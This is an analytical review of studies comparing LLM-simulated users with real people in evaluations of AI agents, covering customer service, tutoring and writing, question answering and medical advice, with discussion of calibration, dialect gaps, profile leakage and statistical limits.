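Seshadri and colleagues had about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt four tasks each, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they first ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, which set the average simulated success rate at 50%. With US participants, the agent's success rate was 45.2% and the calibration error was 15.1 points.

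Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make hard tasks look too hard and moderate tasks look too easy. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

Part of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty accurately. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a $0.8^5$, or about 33%, chance of failing all five runs, and the task then counts as a 0% task. When real people take the customer's role, the agent still succeeds 20% of the time, so the simulation wrongly appears to have underestimated the agent. Likewise, if the agent happens to complete an easy task in all five runs, the simulation can wrongly appear to have overestimated it.

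Seshadri and colleagues don't estimate the size of this effect. It depends on the tasks' true success rates, which nobody knows, but an assumption gives a rough idea. If the true rates range evenly from 0% to 100%, then the tasks that succeeded in $k$ of five runs have an average true rate of $(k+1)/7$:

| Success in five simulated runs | Average true success rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 14 points |
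| 20% | 29% | 9 points |
| 40% | 43% | 3 points |
| 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| 80% | 71% | 9 points |
| 100% | 86% | 14 points |

The average difference in the table is 8.6 points. With only three tasks at each level, chance adds more error, so even a perfect simulator would have an expected calibration error of about 11 points. Both figures depend on how hard the tasks are for the agent. The average difference shrinks to around 5 points if most tasks are very easy or very hard, and grows to around 13 if most are in the middle. Either way, a large part of the reported 15.1 points probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks.

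Another result in the paper fits this explanation. Seshadri and colleagues reran the 18 tasks with an instruction to use fewer polite phrases, and 11 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt, but if the true rates are spread evenly, about 11 tasks would have moved even with an unchanged prompt.

The sorting explains the results on the hardest tasks better than those on the moderate ones. It should lower the success rate on the 60% tasks only to about 57%, but the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. With six groups of only three tasks each, one shortfall of that size isn't very surprising. The overall averages are more reliable. When the researchers reran the same 18 tasks with slightly different prompts, the simulated success rate was between 46.7% and 55.6%, so 50% seems about right. This suggests that testing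 with the simulated customer overestimated the agent's success rate with US participants by around 5 points.

Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as the customer and found a calibration error of 0.096, or 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. Their sorting used the average over all the simulated customers, so luck affected it much less. The studies used different agents, tasks and participants, so the sorting may not explain the whole difference between 9.6 and 15.1. But the 15.1 figure is only weak evidence that GPT-4o is a badly calibrated customer.

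In both studies, GPT-4o was more polite than real people when playing a customer. Seshadri and colleagues found polite words in 39.2% of its messages, compared with 19.9% of people's, and it asked roughly twice as many questions. They found little difference in the number or length of messages, but in Zhou and colleagues' study, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

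### Dialect, age and country

The 45.2% average for the United States hides a large difference between two groups of participants. One group consisted of White speakers of Standard American English and the other of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar. The agent's success rates in Seshadri and colleagues' study were:

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
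|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The difference between the dialect groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The sorting problem can't explain it either, since both groups drew on the same pool of tasks. The difference matters for testing because the simulated success rate of 50% almost exactly matches the first group's rate but is 11 points too high for the second.

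The calibration errors were 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. By the calculation above, a perfect simulator would get an error of about 11.7, so there is little sign that GPT-4o misrepresents the first group's success rate. The second group's error is too large to be explained as the error of a perfect simulator.

It isn't clear that dialect causes the difference. The two groups also differed in race, and perhaps in unmeasured ways, such as their familiarity with studies of this kind. A cleaner test would give the agent the same requests in both dialects. The widest gap, among people aged 55 and over, is based on only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with about 40 people in every other group.

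Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and these differences were not statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also tried giving the simulated customer a typical first name and a city from the participants' country. This lowered the calibration error by 7.9 points for India, raised it by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed it for Nigeria. They sorted the tasks again for each test, so changes of this size could be partly due to chance. There is no sign that a name and a city are enough to simulate customers from a particular country.

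### Who causes the failures

Developers usually want to know why an agent fails as well as how often. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible for each failure.

| Responsible | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
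| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

People were ambiguous, misunderstood things or followed only part of the instruction. Simulated customers did this less, so the agent caused a larger share of the failures in their conversations.

The agent's mix of errors also differed between simulated customers and people. It omitted or misstated facts the customer wanted in 31.4% of conversations with simulated customers, but in 12% to 24% of conversations with people, depending on the group. It took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the wrong item, in 32.2% of simulated conversations. The rate was 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.0% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who used the simulated failures to decide what to fix would probably spend too much time on missing facts and too little on unclear requests.

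Some of the failures that the researchers blame on people may instead come from the role-play. In one task, the customer has $1,131 left on a card and has placed an order for more than $1,160. They first want to split the payment between two cards. If that isn't possible, they want to cancel only the most expensive item, failing that to switch everything to the cheapest versions, and as a last resort to cancel the whole order. A participant who has just read this may well forget a step. Someone with a real order is less likely to forget what they want, though they may be unclear about it in other ways.

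### When the automatic check and the customer disagree

All the success rates so far come from τ-bench's automatic check. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that had failed the check. In 33% of the conversations that had passed, they said the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. So people were about as likely to report success whether or not the agent had passed.

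Some of this disagreement comes from requests that the company's rules forbid. An agent that correctly refuses to cancel a ticket passes the check, but the customer doesn't get what they wanted. The survey had a separate answer for this case, and 81% of the conversations where participants chose it had passed the check.

The disagreement can also arise because participants and the database check rely on different information. Participants can't look at the database, so they may not notice that a refund went to the wrong card, and the check can't account for a customer who changes their mind and happily accepts a different item. A company needs to run the check to find wrong refunds and also ask people whether the agent solved their problem.

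*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports a similar disagreement in a smaller study, in which 36 people had 239 conversations with two agents. The agents passed the automatic check in 29.5% and 36.4% of conversations, but people thought the task was complete in 56.0% and 62.6%.

A language model's ratings are a poor substitute for a customer's. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as close to people's as the average model's, fill in the same survey as people. It overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the length of the scale, and the agent's overall performance by 18%. It also overestimated how likely customers were to use the agent again, but rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

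### What limits these comparisons

Participants in a role-play lose nothing by giving up or by accepting the wrong lamp, so the agent's success rate with people could be too low or too high.

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which the participant had played the role badly. One of the researchers checked 51 conversations and considered 40 of them good, but GPT-5 had rejected 6 of those 40. If it tended to reject confused or careless participants, the remaining participants are more orderly than real customers, and the true gap between people and simulated customers is larger than the reported gap.

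τ-bench itself has flaws. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing at all passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, because in those tasks the correct outcome is an unchanged database. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks: nine had inconsistent rules, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had mistakes in the database or the grading.

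Zhou and colleagues note that people and simulated customers faced the same flawed tasks, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the problem. An agent can pass about 26 of the 165 tasks by doing nothing, whoever the customer is, which makes simulated and human success rates look more alike. Ambiguous instructions may make the rates look less alike, particularly since Yao and colleagues refined the wording based on how models responded. Seshadri and colleagues used only shop tasks, so the airline problems don't affect their results.

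Each of the two main studies also had people talk to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five of the simulated customers, whose order on the index stayed roughly the same. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's calibration error fell from 0.339 to 0.105. The new figure isn't a proper test of calibration, because the human results still came from conversations with GPT-5.2. Even so, such a large change suggests that developers can't assume a calibration error measured with one agent will hold for the next.

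Because each study tested only one agent, neither can show whether tests with simulated customers would identify the better of two. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* offers a little evidence, because its participants talked to two versions of the same agent that differed only in the simulated conversations used to train them. With people, the version trained partly on more varied simulated customers passed the check 7 points more often. In a separate test with the standard simulated customer, two agents trained in these ways both scored 65%.

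With only about 120 conversations per version, the 7-point difference could be chance. The gap between 65% and roughly 33% is too large to be chance, but it probably exaggerates the difference between people and simulated customers. The tasks were not all the same, the program ended any chat in which the agent took more than 90 seconds to reply, and participants saw cards suggesting that they doubt the agent or withhold information. Properly testing whether simulated users rank systems correctly would require people to use many different systems.

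## Predicting people's ratings and answers in tutoring, writing and question answering

Dou and colleagues had people use nine assistants, enough to check whether simulated users rank systems correctly. Their results are the strongest published case for replacing people with simulated users. When the simulated users had detailed profiles, the rank correlation between ratings of their conversations and human ratings was 0.77 in maths tutoring and 0.70 in document writing.

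### How SimulatorArena works

The 107 participants chose a fairly hard maths problem or a document to write, such as an email, a blog post or a story. They talked with a randomly chosen assistant, for more than 20 minutes on average, and then rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers rescaled the ratings to allow for generous and harsh raters, and dropped the tutoring conversations in which the assistant gave away the solution at once. This left 427 tutoring conversations and 459 writing conversations.

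GPT-4o then played each participant in a conversation with the same assistant about the same problem or topic. A later version of GPT-4o read each simulated conversation and rated the assistant on the same scale.

To decide what a profile should contain, the researchers had GPT-4o compare real conversations with simulated ones and list the differences. The final list has 29 style attributes for tutoring and 28 for writing, including how often the person asks for clarification, how they show frustration and whether they make grammatical errors. GPT-4o filled in the list for each participant from their conversation.

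For the main comparison, the researchers grouped tutoring conversations by assistant and difficulty level, and writing conversations by assistant and document type. With nine assistants and three difficulty levels or document types, each task had 27 groups of about 16 conversations. The researchers averaged the human and simulated ratings separately within each group, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of averages.

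### What the profiles added

These are the rank correlations for four of the simulated users, over single conversations, groups and whole assistants:

| Simulated user | Tutoring: single | Tutoring: groups | Tutoring: assistants | Writing: single | Writing: groups | Writing: assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Target message length only | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
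| Interaction style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Full profile | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Giving the simulated user a profile raised the published correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing, but the higher figures come from the best of eight profile versions for each task. Because the best version was chosen after seeing the results, the gain would probably be smaller with new data. The average correlation across all eight versions was 0.69 in tutoring and 0.64 in writing. Every version beat the simulated user without a profile, so profiles seem to help, but the average gain is about half the published one.

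In tutoring, the most useful part of the profile was interaction style, such as how thoroughly the person answers and how often they ask for help. Adding the rest of the profile lowered the correlation to 0.65. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-4o followed each instruction about interaction less reliably when the profile contained more of them.

In writing, the full profile did best of the eight, but a simple note on message length did as well (0.71). The full profile was more useful for predicting how people rated the finished document, with a correlation across groups of 0.81, compared with 0.70 without a profile and 0.74 with the length note.

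In tutoring, the most lifelike simulated user was again not the best predictor of human ratings. It used a profile of writing style plus a length note, and GPT-4o's accuracy at picking out the real person was within about 5 percentage points of chance, compared with 15 points for the interaction-style profile. But its correlation with human ratings was only 0.63.

A simulated conversation with the best profile cost about $0.09 in tutoring and $0.10 in writing, while the same conversation with a person cost $5.33 or $6.50. The simulated cost excludes the human conversation behind each profile, but Dou and colleagues could reuse the profiles to test 18 assistants on 50 maths problems and 51 documents. At these prices, testing each assistant would cost about $10 with simulated users and $600 with people. Finding a good simulated user was expensive, however. The researchers spent about $50,000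 on model use across all their experiments, five times the cost of the human study.

### Why averages agree better than single conversations

A person's rating of one conversation depends on the assistant and the task, but also on the person's mood, their standards and how the conversation happened to go. A simulated user can't predict most of the variation caused by those last three. Averaging ratings over many conversations removes much of that variation and leaves the differences between assistants and tasks.

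Suppose that assistant and task account for 20% of the variation in both human and simulated ratings, and that the rest is unrelated chance. The ordinary correlation $r$ between single ratings is then 0.2. For averages over $m$ conversations it is

$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

which gives 0.8 for groups of 16 and 0.93 for groups of 50. The simulated users are no better at imitating individuals than before. A developer can therefore trust the average over many conversations and still learn almost nothing from a single one, such as whether a particular kind of student would have been annoyed.

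Averaging didn't help when Dou and colleagues ranked whole assistants in writing. Each average covered 51 conversations, but with the full profile, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was only 0.37. This is probably because participants gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so close that with so few conversations their order could easily be chance. The other two, both small Phi-3 models, were clearly worse, and their simulated ratings were lower too. Pearson's correlation, which depends on the size of the differences and not just on the order, was 0.93.

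In tutoring, the assistants' average ratings ranged from 5.6 to 8.4, a wide enough spread to rank them meaningfully. The simulated user without a profile reproduced that ranking best, with a correlation of 0.97 compared with 0.88 for the interaction-style profile. With nine assistants, that difference amounts to a few adjacent assistants swapping places, so it isn't evidence that profiles make the predicted ranking worse. But a developer who only wanted to rank these nine tutors didn't need profiles.

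Current assistants are also hard to rank with simulated users when their scores are close. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulated users to test 18 assistants, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for interaction in writing. The top three tutors scored 8.89, 8.87 and 8.84. Simulated users may be good at identifying a bad assistant, but these results don't justify relying on them to choose between good ones.

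Some of the disagreement comes from the model that does the rating. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its correlation with participants' ratings over the 27 groups was 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing, so even a perfect imitation of the participants would be unlikely to score much higher. The simulated user's correlation was slightly lower than this in tutoring (0.77) and much lower in writing (0.70).

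In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the rating step by training Gemma models on WildChat logs to write the user's next message and record what the user thinks of each answer, including a score from 1 to 5. The models then read the real SimulatorArena conversations, which were not in their training data. Their scores correlated with participants' ratings of single conversations at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for ordinary Gemma models of the same sizes. The improvement was clear for the two smaller models but not for the largest. Even with this training and the whole real conversation to read, the models predicted individual ratings rather poorly.

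### Profiles taken from the conversations they are tested on

A more serious problem with the design is that the researchers took each profile from a participant's conversation with an assistant, then tested whether the simulated user predicted that participant's rating of the same assistant.

Suppose a poor tutor confuses a student, who becomes frustrated and starts giving one-word answers. The student's profile then describes a frustrated person who gives one-word answers. The simulated user behaves this way with the same tutor, and the rater gives the tutor a low score. The prediction is right, but partly because the profile contains information about how the real conversation went. A new assistant might never have frustrated this student, but it would still be tested with the same frustrated simulated user.

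The simulated conversations also reproduce chance differences between the groups of participants in the human study. If one assistant happened to get easygoing participants, it also got easygoing simulated users. This raises agreement with that group's ratings but wouldn't help predict a new group's ratings.

Dou and colleagues did not test for either effect, so both are inferences from the design, but two of their results fit this explanation. Giving the simulated user the full profile raised the correlation between its document ratings and people's, compared assistant by assistant, from 0.57 to 0.90. Yet people's ratings of seven assistants' documents ranged only from 8.20 to 8.53. The order of assistants with such close ratings probably depends a lot on luck, which a simulated user should not be able to predict.

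The other result concerns whether the student gets the maths problem right. The researchers scored this prediction with macro F1, which averages the accuracy scores for right and wrong answers. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 here. The simulated user scored 0.67 with the interaction-style profile and 0.61 without a profile. For comparison, 34 pairs of participants tried the same problem, and in 35% of the pairs one person got it right and the other didn't. By a rough calculation, predicting one person's result from another's would therefore score about 0.61. The simulated user with the profile did better than that, as one would expect if the profile contained information about the conversation. But with only 34 pairs, the score for people could easily be off by 0.1.

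A fair test would use a profile from one conversation to predict the same person's rating of a different assistant. The existing data would partly allow this, because most participants had several conversations. The researchers would also choose the prompt and the type of profile using only, say, six of the assistants, and then check whether the simulated users rank the other three correctly. To learn whether the method works for new people, they would compare the simulated ratings with those of participants who had no part in making the profiles.

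In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why such profiles can fail with a new system, and they name SimulatorArena among the work that uses them. In one example, a shop's old system recommends two products equally often. Customers buy one 80% of the time and the other 20%, so half of all conversations end in a purchase. The researchers label each customer as a buyer or a non-buyer and train a simulator on the labels. A new system always recommends the better-selling product, and 80% of real customers would buy it. But the simulator still makes half its customers buyers, so it predicts a 50% purchase rate and shows no improvement.

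The proof applies to simulators trained on labels that depend on what the system did. Dou and colleagues prompted GPT-4o instead of training it, and their profiles don't directly state the outcome, so the bias may well be smaller. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend using only traits that are fixed before the conversation, such as low patience, and letting frustration depend on what the new system does. SimulatorArena has some such information for writing, because participants answered at least six questions about their document before the chat began.

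### Tests with newer models

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent retest. It used 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps, games and design files. Six simulated users repeated the sessions with nine agents. One of the simulated users followed Dou and colleagues' method, with GPT-5 mini as the user.

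The researchers compared the resulting ranking of the agents with one based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent. In both cases, a model read the user's messages and counted signs of satisfaction, such as accepting the work, against corrections and rejections. Dou and colleagues' method did best, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67, which means it ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly. Guessing would get about 18. A simulated user based on Claude Sonnet 5, with a different kind of profile, got 26 pairs right.

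This result avoids the worst problem with the original study because the profiles and the ranking of the agents came from different sessions. It is good evidence that simulated users can roughly rank systems on tasks where recordings of real users already exist. But a model inferred the ranking from people's messages, not from their own ratings. If the model makes the same mistakes about real and simulated users, the agreement between them will look better than it is.

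Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also found a clear case of a profile that included the old agent's choices. A user asked for speech models that run on an ordinary processor, the agent picked two, and the profile listed those two as requirements. A new agent that chose different but equally good models could therefore lose marks. When the researchers deliberately made some simulated users lastingly dissatisfied with the original agent, agreement on the ranking of the agents fell by 0.06.

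They planted ten faults like this to test whether existing measures of simulator quality would detect them. The measures from SimulatorArena detected six. They did not detect simulated users who pursued a different goal, forgot requirements or favoured one agent. The last failure is especially worrying for anyone who wants to rank agents.

Even without planted faults, a simulated user can be too easy to please. In one session the user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent made the image files, and another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

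Newer models seem better at sounding like the participants. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 3.92 out of 5 for similarity of writing style on SimulatorArena. It also reports that the paper's own trained simulator, MIMESIS-9B, was harder to tell from a person than the leading models were. But MIMESIS-9B came last of the six in Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' test of ranking agents.

Predicting the actual scores is harder than predicting the order. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) repeated SimulatorArena's writing conversations using three newer or smaller models to play the user, with several kinds of profile. A model scored the finished documents out of 10. The scores for the simulated user's document and the real participant's differed by 2.2 to 6.1 points on average, while the scores for two people's documents on the same task differed by 0.9 to 1.5.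 They did not test Dou and colleagues' own profiles, which might have produced closer scores.

Kantharuban and Mueller also tested profiles in customer service, using human conversations from the τ-bench study with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded with 61% of the people. The table gives the difference between this figure and its success rate with each simulated customer, in percentage points:

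| Profile | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* | 45 | 22 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

RealUserSim writes a description of a person from a real conversation. CUE, the researchers' own method, uses a trained model to turn a conversation into instructions for the simulated user's behavior. The instructions from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* make simulated customers look very human, but they made the measured success rate less accurate with all three models. A developer who adds profiles should therefore compare the success rate with the rate for real people again, even if the conversations look much better.

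CUE helped with only one of the three models. Its results for the average success rate don't seem to depend on access to the real conversations used for comparison, since it did about as well when it generated new customers without them.

### ChatBench and human mistakes

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) kept some of their *ChatBench* data separate from the start. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about maths, physics and moral judgement with help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They could ask the AI whatever they liked and earned $0.10 for each correct answer. The full dataset has 396 questions and 7,336 conversations.

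On an ordinary benchmark, where the researchers gave the AI the full question, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points on average. When people used the AI, the gap was 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried the question alone. A developer choosing between the two models could easily make a different decision based on the smaller gap.

The simulated user, another copy of GPT-4o, gets the question and the possible answers and writes a first message to the AI. After each reply, it either gives a final answer or writes another message. The researchers fine-tuned it on people's messages and final answers for 237 questions and kept the other 159 questions for testing.

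For each test question, the simulated user had ten new conversations with each AI. The researchers then compared its accuracy on each question with people's, leaving out questions with fewer than five human answers. In the table, the error is the average difference in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Error, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
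| AI alone, full question | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| Simulated user before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Simulated user after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the simulated user's correlation with people's results. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was lower than that of testing the AI alone, with no user. For Llama, even the fine-tuned version was only slightly better than testing the AI alone (0.65 compared with 0.61), and with 124 questions that difference could be due to chance.

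The main problem before fine-tuning was that the simulated user didn't make human mistakes and got far too many questions right every time. People often leave out something the AI needs, such as a number in a maths problem. Only 34% of human conversations followed the pattern assumed in a benchmark, where the person copies the question almost exactly and then submits the AI's answer.

Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person got the question wrong although GPT-4o always got it right on its own. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. So in most of these failures, the person never had a correct answer to accept or reject. To predict such failures, a simulated user has to ask bad questions the way people do, and it seems to learn this better from examples of real questions than from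 a prompt.

The fine-tuned version could still improve a lot. Only a few people answered each question, so people's accuracy on it is uncertain, but the researchers calculated that a correlation of about 0.9 would be possible if this uncertainty were the only limit.

The test is fairer than SimulatorArena's because the simulated user had never seen conversations about the test questions. But it had seen other conversations with both AIs, and probably with many of the same people, since each participant answered several questions. A developer could reasonably use the simulated user to find new questions of the same kind that people are likely to get wrong with GPT-4o or Llama. Using it for a third AI would mean assuming that people would ask that AI the same sorts of questions, and that the simulated user would react to its answers as people would. Chang and colleagues tested neither assumption.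 With only two AIs, they also couldn't test how well simulated users rank systems. The evidence for ranking comes from SimulatorArena and its retest, both on tasks for which researchers already had conversations with real people.

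## A medical-advice trial and its simulated copy

The simulated users that best predicted people's answers and ratings mostly drew on earlier conversations with real people, which a developer with a new medical chatbot may not have. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial of medical advice from chatbots, then repeated it with a simulated patient given only a prompt and a description of the case.

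### The trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about fairly common problems, from hay fever and gallstones to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). They rewrote each scenario until all three agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A condition counted as relevant if any of the four listed it.

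The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group roughly matched the UK adult population. Each participant did one or two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses, about 60 per scenario. To be correct, a participant had to name at least one relevant condition and, separately, choose the same level of care as the doctors.

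When the models received the full scenario and answered alone, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. They chose the right level of care about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs, which works out to somewhat under half of the control group's responses, compared with about a third for people using a chatbot.

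The 60-point drop in identifying conditions may overstate how much worse people did than the model. An answer counts as correct if it includes one matching condition, so a model that lists six possibilities has an advantage over participants, who named 1.33 on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer because people wrote the answers in both groups.

Exam scores were no better at predicting how well people would do with the models' help. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while under 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

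### Where the right answer got lost

| Relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss happened because participants left out details. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 began with only partial information. In seven of these, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

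Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o recommended lying down in a dark room in one conversation and emergency care in the other. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model. That seems right, but sudden onset is a classic sign of this kind of bleed, so the missing detail was important.

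The figures in the table imply that the model had mentioned a relevant condition in roughly half or more of the cases where the user failed to name one. In ChatBench, by comparison, GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of the failures that Chang and colleagues examined.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, so people did little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. An assistant that asks better questions would fix the low accuracy of the suggestions, but not people's failure to pick out the correct ones.

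### The same trial with simulated patients

For the simulated copy, GPT-4o played the patient. Its prompt said that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday words, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. In each run, it talked to one of the three assistants and then answered the same two questions as the participants. Running each scenario ten times with each assistant produced 300 conversations.

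The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, at least 26 and 13 percentage points above the real participants' rates. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on their own, so a developer who knew this would have seen more than half of the drop with real users from the simulation alone. But the simulation had no control group, so the developer couldn't have learned that people did better without the chatbot.

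The simulated patients also hardly differed from one another. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose a wrong one. If 43% of people choose correctly in a scenario, ten people picked at random will all be right or all be wrong only about 0.4% of the time.

Bean and colleagues tested whether the simulation at least identified the difficult scenarios by fitting a regression line to the accuracy scores from the ten scenarios for each assistant. The slope is the average increase in people's accuracy, in points, for each one-point increase in simulated accuracy. A perfect simulator would have a slope close to 1.

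| Assistant | Slope, level of care | Slope, relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

A slope near zero means that people did no better on scenarios where simulated patients did well than on scenarios where simulated patients did badly. If a developer had time to improve the chatbot's handling of three of the ten scenarios, and picked the three where simulated patients most often failed to name a relevant condition, these results suggest that choosing three at random would work just as well. The slopes give no reason to expect that an improvement in simulation would carry over to people, though they don't test this directly because they compare scenarios, not versions of a chatbot.

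For level of care, the simulated scores predict people's scores better than the slopes suggest. Almost all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, so a slope of 0.33 means people did about 33 percentage points better on the scenarios where simulated patients always succeeded than on those where they always failed. The correlations, calculated from the published margins, are about 0.7 for GPT-4o, 0.6 for Llama 3 and 0.4 for Command R+. The first two are similar to those Chang and colleagues got after fine-tuning on people's own messages. Bean and colleagues call the simulated scores "only weakly predictive" here, which seems a little harsh. With only ten scenarios per assistant, all three correlations are very uncertain.

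### How much the objections matter

More than ten runs per combination would have changed little. For level of care, another ninety runs would mostly have repeated the first ten. For conditions, chance variation in the simulated scores shrinks the slope by a fraction but doesn't bring it to zero. If the true simulated rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, using ten runs would reduce a slope of 0.5 to about 0.42.

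The small number of scenarios is a bigger weakness. For conditions, the margins allow a slope of 0.33 with GPT-4o and 0.5 with Command R+, and either would be somewhat useful. But none of the six margins exceeds 0.62, so the simulation was clearly far from perfect.

The researchers added the simulation after registering their plan for the trial, so they hadn't committed in advance to this prompt or analysis. They took the prompt from earlier research on simulated patients instead of writing a weak one themselves. But it didn't tell the model to forget things, skim the scenario or distrust the answer, and a better simulated patient might have matched people more closely. That isn't certain, because in customer service the instructions that made simulated customers look most human made the measured success rate less accurate.

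The participants were acting too, since they read about a headache instead of having one. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out urgency and stress. A person in real pain might describe it better than someone working from a page of text, or might panic and describe it worse. The difference matters for predicting how real patients would do, but it matters less for comparing the participants with simulated patients, who worked from the same text.

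The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Participants used them between August and October 2024, and current models have more medical knowledge and may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people would do any better with them.

### Newer assistants with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 patients who had urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE leads the conversation, keeping a list of possible diagnoses and missing facts and asking about them. It then asks the patient to correct its summary before it gives an assessment. In 90% of cases, its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from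 the patient's records eight weeks later.

That is well above the 66% to 73% of conversations in which the 2024 models mentioned a relevant condition, although the patients, cases and scoring were different. The result suggests that an assistant that asks good questions can recover much of what people leave out. But the study didn't test whether patients could pick the right diagnosis from the list or decide how urgently they needed care. The patients already had appointments, and clinic staff had ruled out emergencies.

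A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. With only 100 patients, the true rate of serious problems could still be as high as about 3% of conversations. Before any real patient used AMIE, its developers refined its prompts using simulated patients and feedback from clinicians.

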